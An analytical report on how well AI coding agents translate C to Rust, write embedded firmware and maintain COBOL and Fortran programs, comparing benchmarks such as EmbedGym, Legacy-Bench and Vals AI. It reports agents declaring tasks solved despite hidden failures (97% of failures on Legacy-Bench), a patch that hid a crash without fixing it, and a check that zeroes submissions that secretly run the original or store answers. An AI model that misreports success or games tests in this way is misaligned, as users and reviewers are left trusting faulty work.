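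A rollback rate of 0.53% and a PatchBench failure rate of about 41% can both be accurate. PatchBench selects difficult flaws and gives an agent a $5 budget for each, while a production service can spend more on checking and can withhold doubtful repairs. The two figures also measure different failures. People roll back a fix when they notice it has broken something, but they might not notice a repair like the one in mruby, which stopped the reported crash without fixing its cause. A better test of the service would be to fuzz a sample of its accepted fixes and have experts read them.

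### Translating C to Rust

Programmers can use Rust to prevent most memory errors instead of testing for them. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory and rejects code that could use a block after freeing it. Rust also checks positions while the program runs, so a direct Rust version of `first_word_length` would stop at position 5, as Python does.

These guarantees don't fully cover code that programmers mark as `unsafe`, which allows operations the compiler can't check, such as reading from an arbitrary address. *KaPilot* (2026) explains that the programmer then becomes responsible for memory safety, and that a mistake can bring back the errors Rust otherwise prevents. The protection a translation gives therefore depends on how much unsafe code it contains.

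DARPA (2024) started a program called TRACTOR to automate much of the work of translating the world's old C code into Rust. Cost is a major obstacle. The program's manager, Wallach (2026), cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 per line.

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, from C into safe Rust. The C programs were 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. The agents first removed features from the C program until little was left, translated that small version, and then restored the features one at a time, testing after each step. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed one to 11 short interventions from a person.

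The researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and the Rust translation had none of the memory errors among them. Every translation passed all the tests that the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of separate tests that they never saw. A company that replaced its C program because the translation passed the visible tests could therefore remove memory errors but introduce wrong results. Most of the translated programs also ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the C originals.

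Larger translations have kept some unsafe code. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes a system that converted 15 C programs totaling 197,706 lines, an average of about 13,000 each. The system greatly reduced the amount of unsafe code, and every program still passed its tests.

Bun is much larger. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner used agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. According to Willison (2026), the work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. The $165,000 comes to about 31 cents per line, not counting Sumner's time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Code.

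Bun's test suite had about a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it worked on both the old version and the new Rust one. Many old C programs lack such a suite. Even so, the agents' Rust code contained memory errors. In one case, the code passed a block of memory to a C library that would need it later, but Rust freed the block immediately. The code compiled, and the error was found in review by a second copy of Claude that had been told to assume the code was wrong.

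The translation follows the Zig code closely, and Sumner put off much of the work of reducing unsafe code. The FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* quotes one user's count of 10,428 unsafe blocks in the translation. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of Bun still lacked Rust's full protection at that point. The largest program that Wang, Paulsen and colleagues moved to safe Rust is about a thousandth the size of the Linux kernel, and Bun is about a fiftieth of the kernel's size.

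## Embedded firmware: code that compiles and fails on the device

Most firmware is written in C or C++, so it can contain the same memory errors as other programs in those languages. Even without memory errors, firmware can compile cleanly and then fail on the device, because the compiler checks the code without any information about the sensor or motor that the code has to control.

Developers write firmware on an ordinary computer and cross-compile it, meaning the compiler produces instructions for the device's processor rather than the computer's. On the device, the program controls other parts through registers, small storage locations in which each bit has a specific function. In a motor's control register, one bit might start the motor and the next might reverse it. A program that sets the wrong bit still compiles, because it writes a valid number to a valid address.

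Timing causes other faults. The contacts in a push button bounce for a few milliseconds when someone presses it, so a program that doesn't account for this may count one press as several. In *EmbedAgent*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) traced 43 of 108 errors in push-button tasks to this bounce.

Unlike an engineer at a workbench, an agent in a text terminal can't see that a light is on or a valve has closed. Often its only view of a running device is the serial log, the text that the firmware itself sends back over a cable.

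### A light sensor stuck in one mode

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the firmware has to switch a sensor between measuring ultraviolet (UV) light and ambient light every second and print both readings. An agent's first version wrote the wrong control bit when it switched to UV mode, so the sensor stayed in ambient mode and the UV reading was always zero.

With only a compiler, the agent saw no errors and submitted the faulty program. With a serial log, it repeatedly saw `UV: 0, AL: 45000`. Zero is a normal UV reading indoors, so the agent concluded that the program worked.

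The agent found the fault only when it could change the simulated light. It set the UV level to 1,500 and the ambient level to 49,380, and two seconds later the log showed `UV: 0, AL: 49380`. The UV reading had not changed. The agent corrected the control bit, ran the test again and got a UV reading of 1,500.

The earlier log was accurate, but a correct program would have printed much the same thing in a room with no UV light. To expose such a fault, a test needs an input that makes the correct and faulty programs behave differently.

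### How the simulator works

EmbedGym, Zhao and colleagues' simulator, imitates the device's processor one instruction at a time, so it runs the same file a developer would load onto the device. It connects the processor to software models of 41 parts, such as sensors and displays, to a program that calculates circuit voltages, and to virtual phones and servers. An agent uses it through three commands: `set` changes a physical quantity such as temperature, `do` performs an action such as pressing a button, and `read` returns the state of the hardware.

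The simulator also grades each program by replaying a hidden script of inputs and checks. One script might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and after another second check that the display shows "31" and an alarm light is on. The program passes only if every check succeeds.

The checks follow the simulated processor's clock, so a slow host computer doesn't affect the result. Xu and colleagues used an online simulator that ran in real time, and their tasks had to hold every state for at least two seconds to allow for network delays, so their benchmark couldn't test events lasting only milliseconds.

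Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, EmbedGym-Bench, has 598 tasks for six combinations of chip and framework (the libraries and build tools a developer uses). Eight models attempted every task once at each of three levels of feedback, for 14,352 runs.

### Results by chip and framework

With compiler feedback only, 99.7% of the agents' programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the hardware checks. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% depending on the model. Compiling was a large obstacle a year earlier, when Xu and colleagues found syntax errors in 211 of 504 programs that models had written for ESP-IDF, the framework from the maker of the ESP32 chips. Those models wrote each program in a single attempt.

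The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, first with compiler feedback only and then when the agent could also change inputs and inspect the hardware. ESP32-S3 and nRF52840 are chips common in wireless devices. Arduino, a framework popular with hobbyists, hides much of the hardware behind simple commands. ESP-IDF and the small operating system Zephyr are common in commercial products and leave more of the setup to the programmer.

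| Model | ESP32-S3, Arduino | ESP32-S3, ESP-IDF | nRF52840, Arduino | nRF52840, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93 → 98 | 91 → 98 | 93 → 99 | 90 → 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 → 99 | 90 → 99 | 89 → 94 | 80 → 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 → 96 | 87 → 99 | 93 → 93 | 79 → 92 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 → 97 | 92 → 95 | 85 → 93 | 85 → 93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81 → 94 | 76 → 94 | 68 → 76 | 73 → 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 → 92 | 65 → 78 | 63 → 69 | 58 → 71 |
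| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81 → 90 | 54 → 73 | 68 → 76 | 27 → 51 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 73 → 86 | 56 → 68 | 59 → 75 | 27 → 58 |

Each chip has the same tasks in both of its frameworks. With compiler feedback only, the average pass rate was 9.2 points lower in ESP-IDF than in Arduino, and 12.3 points lower in Zephyr. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate fell by only two or three points, while those of the two open models at the bottom of the table fell by 32 and 41 points in Zephyr. In the worst case, 73% of a model's programs failed.

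All of these frameworks use C or C++, so a benchmark could cover both languages well and still miss a model's large weakness in writing Zephyr code. Someone choosing a model for a Zephyr product would need results on Zephyr tasks.

GPT-6.1 Sol's lead may be slightly inflated. Zhao and colleagues used it to write the tasks and their reference solutions, so the benchmark contains only tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve while building it. This doesn't affect the comparison between feedback levels, since each model faced the same tasks at all three.

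Frameworks mattered even more in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who asked models to move 126 Arduino projects to other boards. The best model succeeded on 73.8% when the new version was in MicroPython, a form of Python for microcontrollers, but on 29.4% when it used ESP-IDF. The boards also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap.

Translating code between some platforms is still hard for models. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating code between operating systems for small devices. The average pass rate was about 17% for translations from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread. The translated code often looked reasonable but misused the new system's functions, for example because the model had misread what a parameter meant.

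### Expert notes for unfamiliar hardware

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, suggest that models do worse in Zephyr because there is less public material about it. If so, adding the missing knowledge to the prompt should help. They tested this with IoT-SkillsBench, which has 42 tasks on each of three real boards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each program without feedback, and a person loaded it onto the board and watched what happened.

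| Correct on the first attempt, out of 42 | Arduino | ESP-IDF | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| Notes written by a model from memory | 39 | 26 | 19 |
| Notes written by experts | 41 | 40 | 39 |

Without notes, the ESP-IDF and Zephyr programs failed 34 times. In 26 of those cases, the program compiled and then misbehaved. Short notes from experts removed nearly all of these failures. Notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from memory made Zephyr results worse, perhaps because they repeated the model's mistaken assumptions.

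The experts wrote their notes after seeing the model's code, compiler errors and behavior on the same tasks, so the notes would probably help less with new problems, as with the Brainfuck library. A company that builds many products on one board could still benefit, since it will see many of the same mistakes again.

### Why a serial log barely helped

Across all models and boards in EmbedGym-Bench, agents passed an average of 79.9% of tasks when they had compiler feedback, 80.8% when they could also read the serial log, and 89.1% when they could control the inputs and inspect the hardware.

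The small gain from the log is the net result of many changes in both directions. Agents with the log passed a task they had failed without it in 7.1% of cases, and failed a task they had passed without it in 6.1%. Zhao and colleagues think that readings from idle sensors misled the agents, as in the light-sensor example. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per level.

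The gain from interaction is much less likely to be due to chance. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the pass rate was higher with interaction than with compiler feedback in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and target, and the same in the other two.

Controlling the inputs helped more on tasks with analog inputs, such as a knob or a light-dependent voltage, than on tasks that involve a phone or server. Of the analog tasks that agents had failed with only a compiler, they passed 29% with the log and 83% with control of the inputs. For phone and server tasks, the figures were 21% and 27%. We would expect this difference because the log already shows the phone's or server's replies.

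Extra steps did little to make up for weaker feedback. In the 30 steps after a program first compiled, the pass rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with compiler feedback and 18.2 with interaction. Spending more on the model was also inefficient. GPT-6 Luna with interaction passed 89.0% of tasks at an average cost of $0.0026, while Grok 4.6 with only a compiler passed 89.5% at $0.075, about 29 times as much.

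Agents that still failed had usually done some testing. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 failures at the highest feedback level and found that the agent had run the simulator with changed inputs in 96.8% of them. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in the simulator's output. In another 34.9%, it tried only ordinary inputs and missed the case that failed, and in 18.8% it ran out of steps or money.

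Experiments on real hardware found similar difficulties. In *LoopHIL* (2026), agents programmed a small wireless tag, some with access to a logic analyzer, an instrument that records the signal on a pin. With the analyzer, completion rose from 67% to 83% in a scaffold that offered it as a ready-made tool. Without that scaffold, completion fell from 50% to 33%, and most agents never captured a signal. One agent saw that the tag's processor wasn't running and blamed the wiring. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from only six runs, and each change may reflect a single run.

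### Grading methods that accept faulty firmware

Several earlier projects judged firmware by the same evidence that misled the agent in the light-sensor task. IoTPilot, for example, checks that a program compiles and contains the expected library functions. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) loads each program onto a real board, but then judges it from debug messages that the model wrote into its own code.

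A debug message can report what the programmer intended instead of what the hardware did. Yang and colleagues' own illustration contains such a mistake, in a program that should turn on a light above 30 °C. The faulty version turns the light's pin off and then prints "LED turned ON". The log beside it reads "LED turned OFF" at 32 °C, which the code shown couldn't have produced. If someone ran that code, the message would look right while the light stayed off, and the check could miss the fault.

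Yang and colleagues report that their system completed 86.5% of its tasks, but this figure measures whether the code called the same library functions as a human solution, with the same parameters. A correct program that used different functions could fail this check, which also doesn't test whether the device worked. On the Arduino tasks in EmbedGym-Bench, the same system averaged between 67% and 82% with three newer models, which was worse than a general agent with only a compiler.

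Zhao and colleagues also ran their hardware tests on programs that the older methods had accepted. Depending on the board, 29.0% to 38.7% of the programs accepted for compiling failed, as did 24.9% to 37.6% of those accepted for their debug messages. The paper describes this as accepting "25–39% of broken firmwares," but the percentages are shares of the accepted programs, and the share of broken programs accepted could be far higher. Nearly all the broken firmware that current agents write compiles, so a method that only requires a program to compile would accept nearly all of it.

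### Controllers with safety rules

Most of the faults so far involve a wrong bit, pin or formula, but firmware can communicate perfectly with its hardware and still control it dangerously. García-Carrasco and colleagues' benchmark, the source of the earlier water-tank example, focuses on this second kind of fault. It has five control tasks for a simulated ESP32 chip. A second program simulates the tank or machine, and its readings respond to the firmware's commands, so if the firmware stops heating too late, the measured temperature rises too far.

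| Task | Safety and sequence rules |
|---|---|
| Water tank | Turn the pump off if a reading is invalid or more than a second old |
| Heating chamber | Turn the heater off if readings stop; never exceed 56 °C, even though the temperature responds slowly |
| Pressure vessel | Keep the vent open until valid pressure and door readings have both arrived; give an open door priority; never run the compressor with the vent open |
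| Mixing tank | Keep the heater off when the liquid level is below 55; never exceed 51 °C |
| Filter tank | Wait for three clear-water readings, then at least 400 milliseconds, before draining; start again after a disturbance |

The pressure vessel's rules are interlocks, which prevent dangerous combinations of actions. They are hard to test because the two sensors report independently. A controller might pass a test in which both sensors work and still run the compressor after the door sensor stops reporting.

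Seven models attempted each task three times under four feedback conditions, for 420 runs. The table shows how many runs passed for all seven models combined and for three of them individually.

| Feedback | All models, out of 105 | GPT-5.4, out of 15 | Qwen3.5-27B, out of 15 | Qwen3.5-35B, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submission, with no testing aids | 37 (35%) | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| The agent's own tests before one submission | 39 (37%) | 14 | 9 | 4 |
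| Pass or fail after each submission | 48 (46%) | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Details of hidden test failures after each submission | 56 (53%) | 14 | 12 | 10 |

García-Carrasco and colleagues consider the second condition the most realistic, because engineers rarely have hidden tests to consult. Agents did barely better in that condition than with a single attempt. Qwen3.5-35B passed four runs when it relied on its own tests and ten when it received details of its failures. It could often fix a fault once told about it, but it rarely found one by itself.

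This seems to conflict with EmbedGym, where agents improved by about nine points when they could run their own experiments. The ESP32 benchmark is too small to contradict that result. If we treat its runs as independent, the effect of the agents' own testing could range from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 15. Differences between the tasks may also matter. In many EmbedGym tasks, changing one input exposes the fault, whereas testing the pressure vessel requires thinking of a particular order of events.

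The filter tank was the hardest task. When agents had to rely on their own tests, only GPT-5.4 solved it, in two of three attempts. The task requires a state machine, meaning the controller must remember which stage it is in and go back when conditions change. Huang and colleagues found that models were reasonably good at drawing a diagram of a state machine but much worse at turning one into working code. Ten of the 12 embedded developers they interviewed described state machines as core to their work.

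García-Carrasco and colleagues left out the electrical side of the problem. Their firmware receives a line of text such as `SENSE LEVEL 25` and replies with `ACT PUMP ON`, so it never has to set up a real sensor. A model could do well on this benchmark and still make the light-sensor mistake. A model could also pass EmbedGym's sensor tasks and still mishandle a door sensor that sends nothing, so a pump maker would want both kinds of test.

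### What simulation leaves out

Zhao and colleagues checked their simulator against real boards by running one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks. The board gave the same result as the simulator for 59 of the 60 programs (98.3%). All 30 programs that passed in simulation also worked on the board, but with a sample this small, the true failure rate for such programs could still be up to about 10%.

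The one disagreement involved a compass sensor. According to its datasheet, the sensor holds its readings until a program has read all three axes. An agent's program read only two, so the simulated compass froze at its first value. The program appeared to work on the physical board because the board had a clone of the sensor that didn't enforce this rule. The simulator's result was more useful, since the program would fail with a sensor that followed the datasheet. A test on one physical board can therefore miss faults that would appear after a manufacturer changed suppliers.

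Other faults exist only in the physical circuit. One of Li and colleagues' tasks connected a 5-volt clock module to a 3.3-volt board, which made the board unstable. No change to the firmware could fix it, and an agent that assumed the fault was in its code could keep editing indefinitely. Yang and colleagues note that intermittent errors on the connections between chips are hard to diagnose, and that a person may need to inspect the hardware. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that only real hardware can fully reveal sensor noise, communication delays and unstable behavior at startup.

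Changes that look harmless in code can also disrupt timing on the device. In *LoopHIL*, agents that had established a working radio link then had to reduce the tag's power use. Completion with the better scaffold fell from 83% to 17%, partly because the extra work used up the time limit and partly because power-saving changes could shift the signal's timing.

Some timing faults are too rare for a short test to catch, even on real hardware. Suppose an 8-bit processor reads a two-byte counter one byte at a time. The counter is at 255, so the program reads 255 from the low byte. Before it reads the high byte, an interrupt (a signal that makes the processor pause its work) raises the counter to 256. The program then reads 1 from the high byte and combines the two bytes into 511. If this happens once in a million reads and the program reads the counter 100 times a second, the error appears about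 once every three hours. A test of a few seconds will almost certainly miss it. Repeating the test in a simulator like EmbedGym doesn't help much, because identical inputs produce identical timing.

Faults caused by memory wear take even longer to appear. Many devices store settings in memory that can be written only a limited number of times. If the limit is 100,000 writes and the firmware saves a setting to the same location every second, that location reaches its limit in about 28 hours. An agent could find this fault by counting writes in a simulation, but it would have to think to check, because the program behaves correctly until the memory fails.

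Testing on real boards is also slow. Li and colleagues needed about 100 hours of human work to check their programs, whereas a simulator can grade thousands without supervision. A sensible compromise is to let agents work in simulation, then test the final firmware on several physical units, including some with parts from different suppliers. Makers of medical devices and cars would still need the documented evidence that functional-safety standards require.

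## Legacy systems: COBOL, Fortran and programs without tests

A payroll or billing program's mistakes are harder to see than a tank pump that has failed to stop, because it produces a file of numbers, and a wrong number looks much like a right one. The file often goes straight to another program, so the first person to notice a mistake may be the employee who receives the wrong pay.

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) names COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic as low-resource languages that support critical infrastructure. OpenAI adds that weather forecasts and reactor safety analyses depend on Fortran, and that COBOL supports 95% of cash machine transactions. The COBOL figure comes from IBM, which sells mainframes.

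### How half a byte changes a total

COBOL programs often store money as packed decimals. Each byte has two halves, and each half holds one digit, except that the last half holds the sign. Programmers write the sign as C for a positive amount and D for a negative one. A health insurance deduction of $125.00 therefore takes up three bytes, `12 50 0C`. The data contain no decimal point. The program supplies it in the line that declares the field:

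```cobol
05 HEALTH-DEDUCTION  PIC S9(3)V99 COMP-3.
```

`S` means the amount has a sign, `9(3)` allows three digits, `V` marks the place of the decimal point, `99` allows two more digits, and `COMP-3` means packed decimal.

Suppose an agent translates the payroll program into Java and writes a routine that reads the five digits correctly but ignores the sign. One of three employees is due a refund.

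| Employee | Bytes in the file | Correct deduction | Deduction in the Java version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `12 50 0C` | $125.00 | $125.00 |
| B | `08 00 0C` | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| C (refund) | `04 00 0D` | −$40.00 | $40.00 |
| Total | | $165.00 | $245.00 |

The total is $80 too high, and employee C pays $40 instead of getting it back. The program finishes without an error, and it would pass any test that didn't include a refund.

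Copying the file can also damage it. IBM mainframes usually store text in a code called EBCDIC, while most other computers use ASCII or a code based on it. A conversion program replaces each EBCDIC character with its ASCII equivalent, which works for names but corrupts packed amounts. The middle byte of `12 50 0C` is also the EBCDIC code for "&", which is 26 in ASCII, so the conversion produces `12 26 0C`, a valid deduction of $122.60.

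Many legacy files have fixed-width records, with no commas or labels between the fields. A payroll program, for example, finds an employee's deduction by counting bytes from the start of the record. If an agent's rewrite of the program that produces the file drops one trailing space from the employee's name, every later field in the record moves by one byte, and the payroll program reads the wrong bytes as the deduction.

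Real tasks combine these difficulties. In one task from the Legacy-Bench benchmark, Tchourakov and colleagues ask an agent to repair a COBOL system that calculates what railroads owe each other for using freight cars. The agent must fix four modules and write a fifth. The input is in EBCDIC with packed rates, the rules depend on where a car was in each of 24 hours, and the three output files need records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes.

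### Rules that exist only in the code

An agent could get every byte right and still change how the business operates. OpenAI notes that legacy programs often have incomplete documentation, that their original developers may have left, and that some business rules exist only in the code.

Rounding is a small example. When a COBOL result has more decimal places than its field, the program drops the extra digits unless the programmer wrote `ROUNDED`. A tax of 6.2% on $1,234.50 comes to $76.539, which the COBOL program stores as $76.53. A Java version that rounds to the nearest cent gives $76.54. The code doesn't show whether the original programmer left out `ROUNDED` on purpose, and other programs may now depend on the lower figure. The two versions would differ by a cent on about half of all payments. For a payroll of 590,000 people, about the size of the National Finance Center's, the difference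 would total about $2,950 every pay period.

Agents can also omit rules. TechChannel describes a test in which an agent had to extract the business rules from two public COBOL programs that the US government once used to calculate Medicare payments. In all three runs, it produced no rules for the paragraph (a named block of COBOL statements) that contained the main payment calculation. A reviewer who read only the agent's list would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

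According to the article, the omission happened because agents choose what to open next based on what they have already seen, which doesn't guarantee that they read every paragraph. Three runs on two programs can't show how common such omissions are. This one seems fairly easy to prevent, because an ordinary script can list all the paragraphs and compare them with the agent's notes. It would be harder to notice that an agent had misunderstood a paragraph it did read.

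### Limited access to the mainframe

Tchourakov and colleagues point out that engineers usually reach a mainframe through restricted terminals and submit programs as batch jobs, which run when the system schedules them. An agent needs a special scaffold to work this way, and each attempt may take much longer than on a laptop, where an agent can change a line and rerun the program within seconds.

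Legacy-Bench runs its COBOL tasks in containers with GnuCOBOL. It only approximates the scripts that control mainframe jobs, the CICS system that handles live transactions, and the IMS database. The agents it tested could therefore run their code more easily than they could have at most banks.

### What Legacy-Bench found

Factory, which built Legacy-Bench, would benefit if customers believed that ordinary agents fail at this work and that its own agent, Droid, does better. Its results are still the most detailed on COBOL maintenance, and the main finding isn't flattering to Droid either.

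The benchmark has hundreds of tasks in six language families: COBOL (46% of the tasks), Java 7 (32%), BASIC (6%), and C89 (the 1989 version of C), Fortran and assembly language (5% each). Agents fix bugs, write new features or move programs to another language, and hidden tests grade the result. Tchourakov and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold in spring 2026. Pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%, although the same models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

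Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java 7 and worst in COBOL. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each language gives. When a Java program fails, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to the error. The agent reads it, changes the code and tries again. A COBOL program with a badly declared field compiles, runs and writes a plausible file, so the agent gets no sign of the error.

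In one payroll task, for example, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. The program still passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests. The agent couldn't see the five failures, found nothing wrong with its output and stopped.

In 97% of all failures on the benchmark, the agent treated the task as solved. If that rate applied equally to every agent, the best combination, which failed 57.5% of the tasks, would have falsely reported success on about 56% of all tasks. Only 43% of its reported successes would then be correct (42.5 ÷ 98.3).

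Most of the incorrect programs were nearly right. The most common fault was one wrong calculation that affected other values. Almost as often, the agent handled the usual cases but missed some rarer ones, such as a parser that handled only five of seven special characters. Other programs had correct logic but produced output in the wrong format, such as a whole number where the next program needed decimals.

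### Model rankings by language

The models' strengths differed by language much more than one would expect from their overall scores.

| Model | Overall pass rate | Results by language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 42.5% | Best in COBOL (34.8%), poor in C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | Best in BASIC (81.0%), at least 29.7% in every language |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | Best in C (34.3%), level with GPT in Java 7 (54.2%), 18.1% in COBOL |
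| GLM-5 | 32.2% | 40.6% in Java 7, tied for best at moving programs out of Fortran (67%), 0% at fixing assembly bugs |

A bank that chose Opus 4.6 because of the model's score in C would get about half the pass rate of GPT-5.3-Codex in COBOL. This comparison is fairly reliable because nearly half of the tasks are in COBOL. The scores for C, Fortran and assembly are much less certain. In a benchmark of 400 tasks, each of those languages would have about 20, so one task would change a score by five points.

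Some of Factory's conclusions are stronger than its data support. Tchourakov and colleagues describe agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as "near zero," which is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 34.8%. They also say that every model failed completely in at least one language family, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest score was 29.7%. They call COBOL itself the bottleneck because it accounts for 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved. But the tasks weren't matched across languages, so the COBOL ones may simply have been harder, and the railroad task would be difficult in any language.

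All the agents failed on 44 tasks, but if "hundreds" means at least 200 tasks, 78% or more were solved by at least one agent, nearly twice the best agent's own rate. The agents evidently differed in which other tasks they failed. Running several models on the same task could therefore help, but many COBOL programs lack the tests needed to identify the correct result.

Factory's comparison of scaffolds deserves the most caution. Tchourakov and colleagues list four models that ran in both Droid and another company's scaffold. Droid's lead ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Each agent attempted each task once, and even with 400 tasks, chance could move a score near 40% by almost five points. The lead may be real, since Droid led with all four models, but it is small compared with the differences between models.

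### OpenAI's tests of COBOL and Fortran

OpenAI published much higher scores in October 2026. It says it worked on these languages because developers and business customers reported that models often struggled with them. It built two tests, one for writing new software and one for moving old software to another language.

In MultiLangBench, the test for new software, a model must write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, the small database found in most phones and browsers. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*.

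This compares languages better than Legacy-Bench does, since the tasks are matched. But the average alone is weak evidence about COBOL, because a model would average 87.4% whether it scored that in every language or scored 92% in 19 languages and zero in the last. SQLite is also unusually easy to copy in one respect, because its documentation, code and many of its tests are public, unlike those of a bank's interest calculation. An engine that fails one test in eight couldn't yet replace SQLite, though writing one in COBOL is still impressive.

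The second test is closer to what a payroll office would want. A model has to translate an existing COBOL program into another language without changing its behavior. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9%, according to press reports.

The practical meaning of such a number depends on what it measures. If it is the share of tests passed, a program with 200 tests would fail about four, and all four might concern refunds. If it is the share of programs that were entirely correct, an office with 500 programs of similar difficulty would end up with about ten faulty ones and would still have to find them. OpenAI designed the test and also sells the model, so an outside result is a useful check.

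### A 70% ceiling in an independent test

Vals AI's *Code Migration* offers one, and at first it looks much less favorable. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score, 69.83%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.17%, GPT-6 Astra 67.74% and GPT-6.1 Sol 65.12%.

An agent in this benchmark works offline to rewrite a program in another language. Vals AI runs hidden tests on the new version and scores it by the share it passes. A separate check gives a zero to any submission that secretly runs the original program or contains stored answers.

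Only a quarter of the score concerns COBOL. The benchmark has 30 command-line programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++, each of which the agent moves to the other four languages. It also has ten COBOL programs to move to Java, some of them open-source and some written for the benchmark. Each of the 40 source programs counts equally, so

overall score = ¾ × command-line score + ¼ × COBOL score

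and therefore

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score.

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this gives 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 = 70.0. The same calculation for other models produces a strange pattern. Rounding could make each result wrong by up to 0.2 points.

| Model | Command-line programs | Overall | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.83 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5 | 65.12 | 70.0 |
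| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1 | 55.06 | 39.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.1 | 44.57 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8 | 34.98 | 68.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 17.4 | 30.56 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 17.31 | 36.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1 | 7.55 | about 0 |

Of the 79 models on the leaderboard, 25 score 70.0 on COBOL, within rounding error, and none scores clearly higher. Those 25 models range from 17.4% to 69.8% on the command-line programs, so they can't all be equally good. The simplest explanation is that each passes every test for seven of the COBOL programs and none for the other three. Several lower scores are close to 60%, 50% or 40%, which is what we would expect if those models failed every test for one, two or three more programs.

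A fault in the tests or setup of the three remaining programs seems more likely than extreme difficulty. If difficulty were the reason, Sonnet 5.5 should have got at least a little further than Mistral Large 4. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised test suites and runs in a different scaffold, Pi. The revision is consistent with a fault in the original version but doesn't prove there was one.

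On this reading, Vals AI's result and OpenAI's 97.9% hardly conflict. GPT-6.1 Sol reproduced nearly everything any model could in the COBOL part, and its overall score is lower because the command-line programs were harder. Even if the three programs were sound, both results could be correct, since OpenAI tested different programs.

The calculated scores are also some of the best evidence that models have improved at COBOL. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed almost none of the COBOL tests, while the later Haiku 5.5 reached the ceiling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also reached it, and cost an average of $0.94 per task across the whole benchmark, compared with $75.83 for Sonnet 5.5. An office with programs like these seven could probably use a cheap model.

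Vals AI reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test for any of the command-line programs, which it did in 6 of 120 migrations. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests in 89 migrations and at least 65% in 78. This comparison doesn't mention Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so it may predate their results.

The target language made little difference on average but mattered more for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69.8% when migrating programs to Java and 55.4% when migrating them to Python. With about 24 migrations into each language, a few complete failures could produce a gap of that size.

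### Why Legacy-Bench looks so much worse

Newer models can't fully explain why COBOL scores rose so much between April and October, because GPT-5.4 was tested on both benchmarks. Running in Droid, it solved 40.7% of Legacy-Bench, where COBOL migration rarely succeeded with any model. It scored 68.5% on Vals AI's COBOL programs, just below the ceiling.

Scoring explains part of the difference. Legacy-Bench gives credit for a task only if the whole solution is right, so the payroll program with the wrong deduction scores zero. Vals AI would give it 83% for passing 24 of 29 tests. But GPT-5.4 probably reproduced six of Vals AI's COBOL programs completely and most of a seventh, so it would have scored well on that benchmark under either rule.

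The tasks also differ in what the agent can check its work against. An agent that moves a working program to Java can run both versions on any input and compare the results. It would find the sign error in the payroll example as soon as it tried a refund. An agent that repairs a faulty COBOL program or adds a feature has no correct version to compare with, so it must work out the right answer from the instructions. Legacy-Bench's agents often made mistakes at this step.

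This can't explain why COBOL migration also went badly on Legacy-Bench, since those agents could have compiled the original too. Perhaps they seldom did, or perhaps Factory's migration tasks required more exact file formats. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, and Factory may not have.

The autumn results are encouraging for a payroll office that wants to replace a self-contained COBOL program with Java. If the office instead wants an agent to update the tax rules in its existing COBOL program, the most detailed evidence is still from Legacy-Bench, which tested models that are now several generations old.

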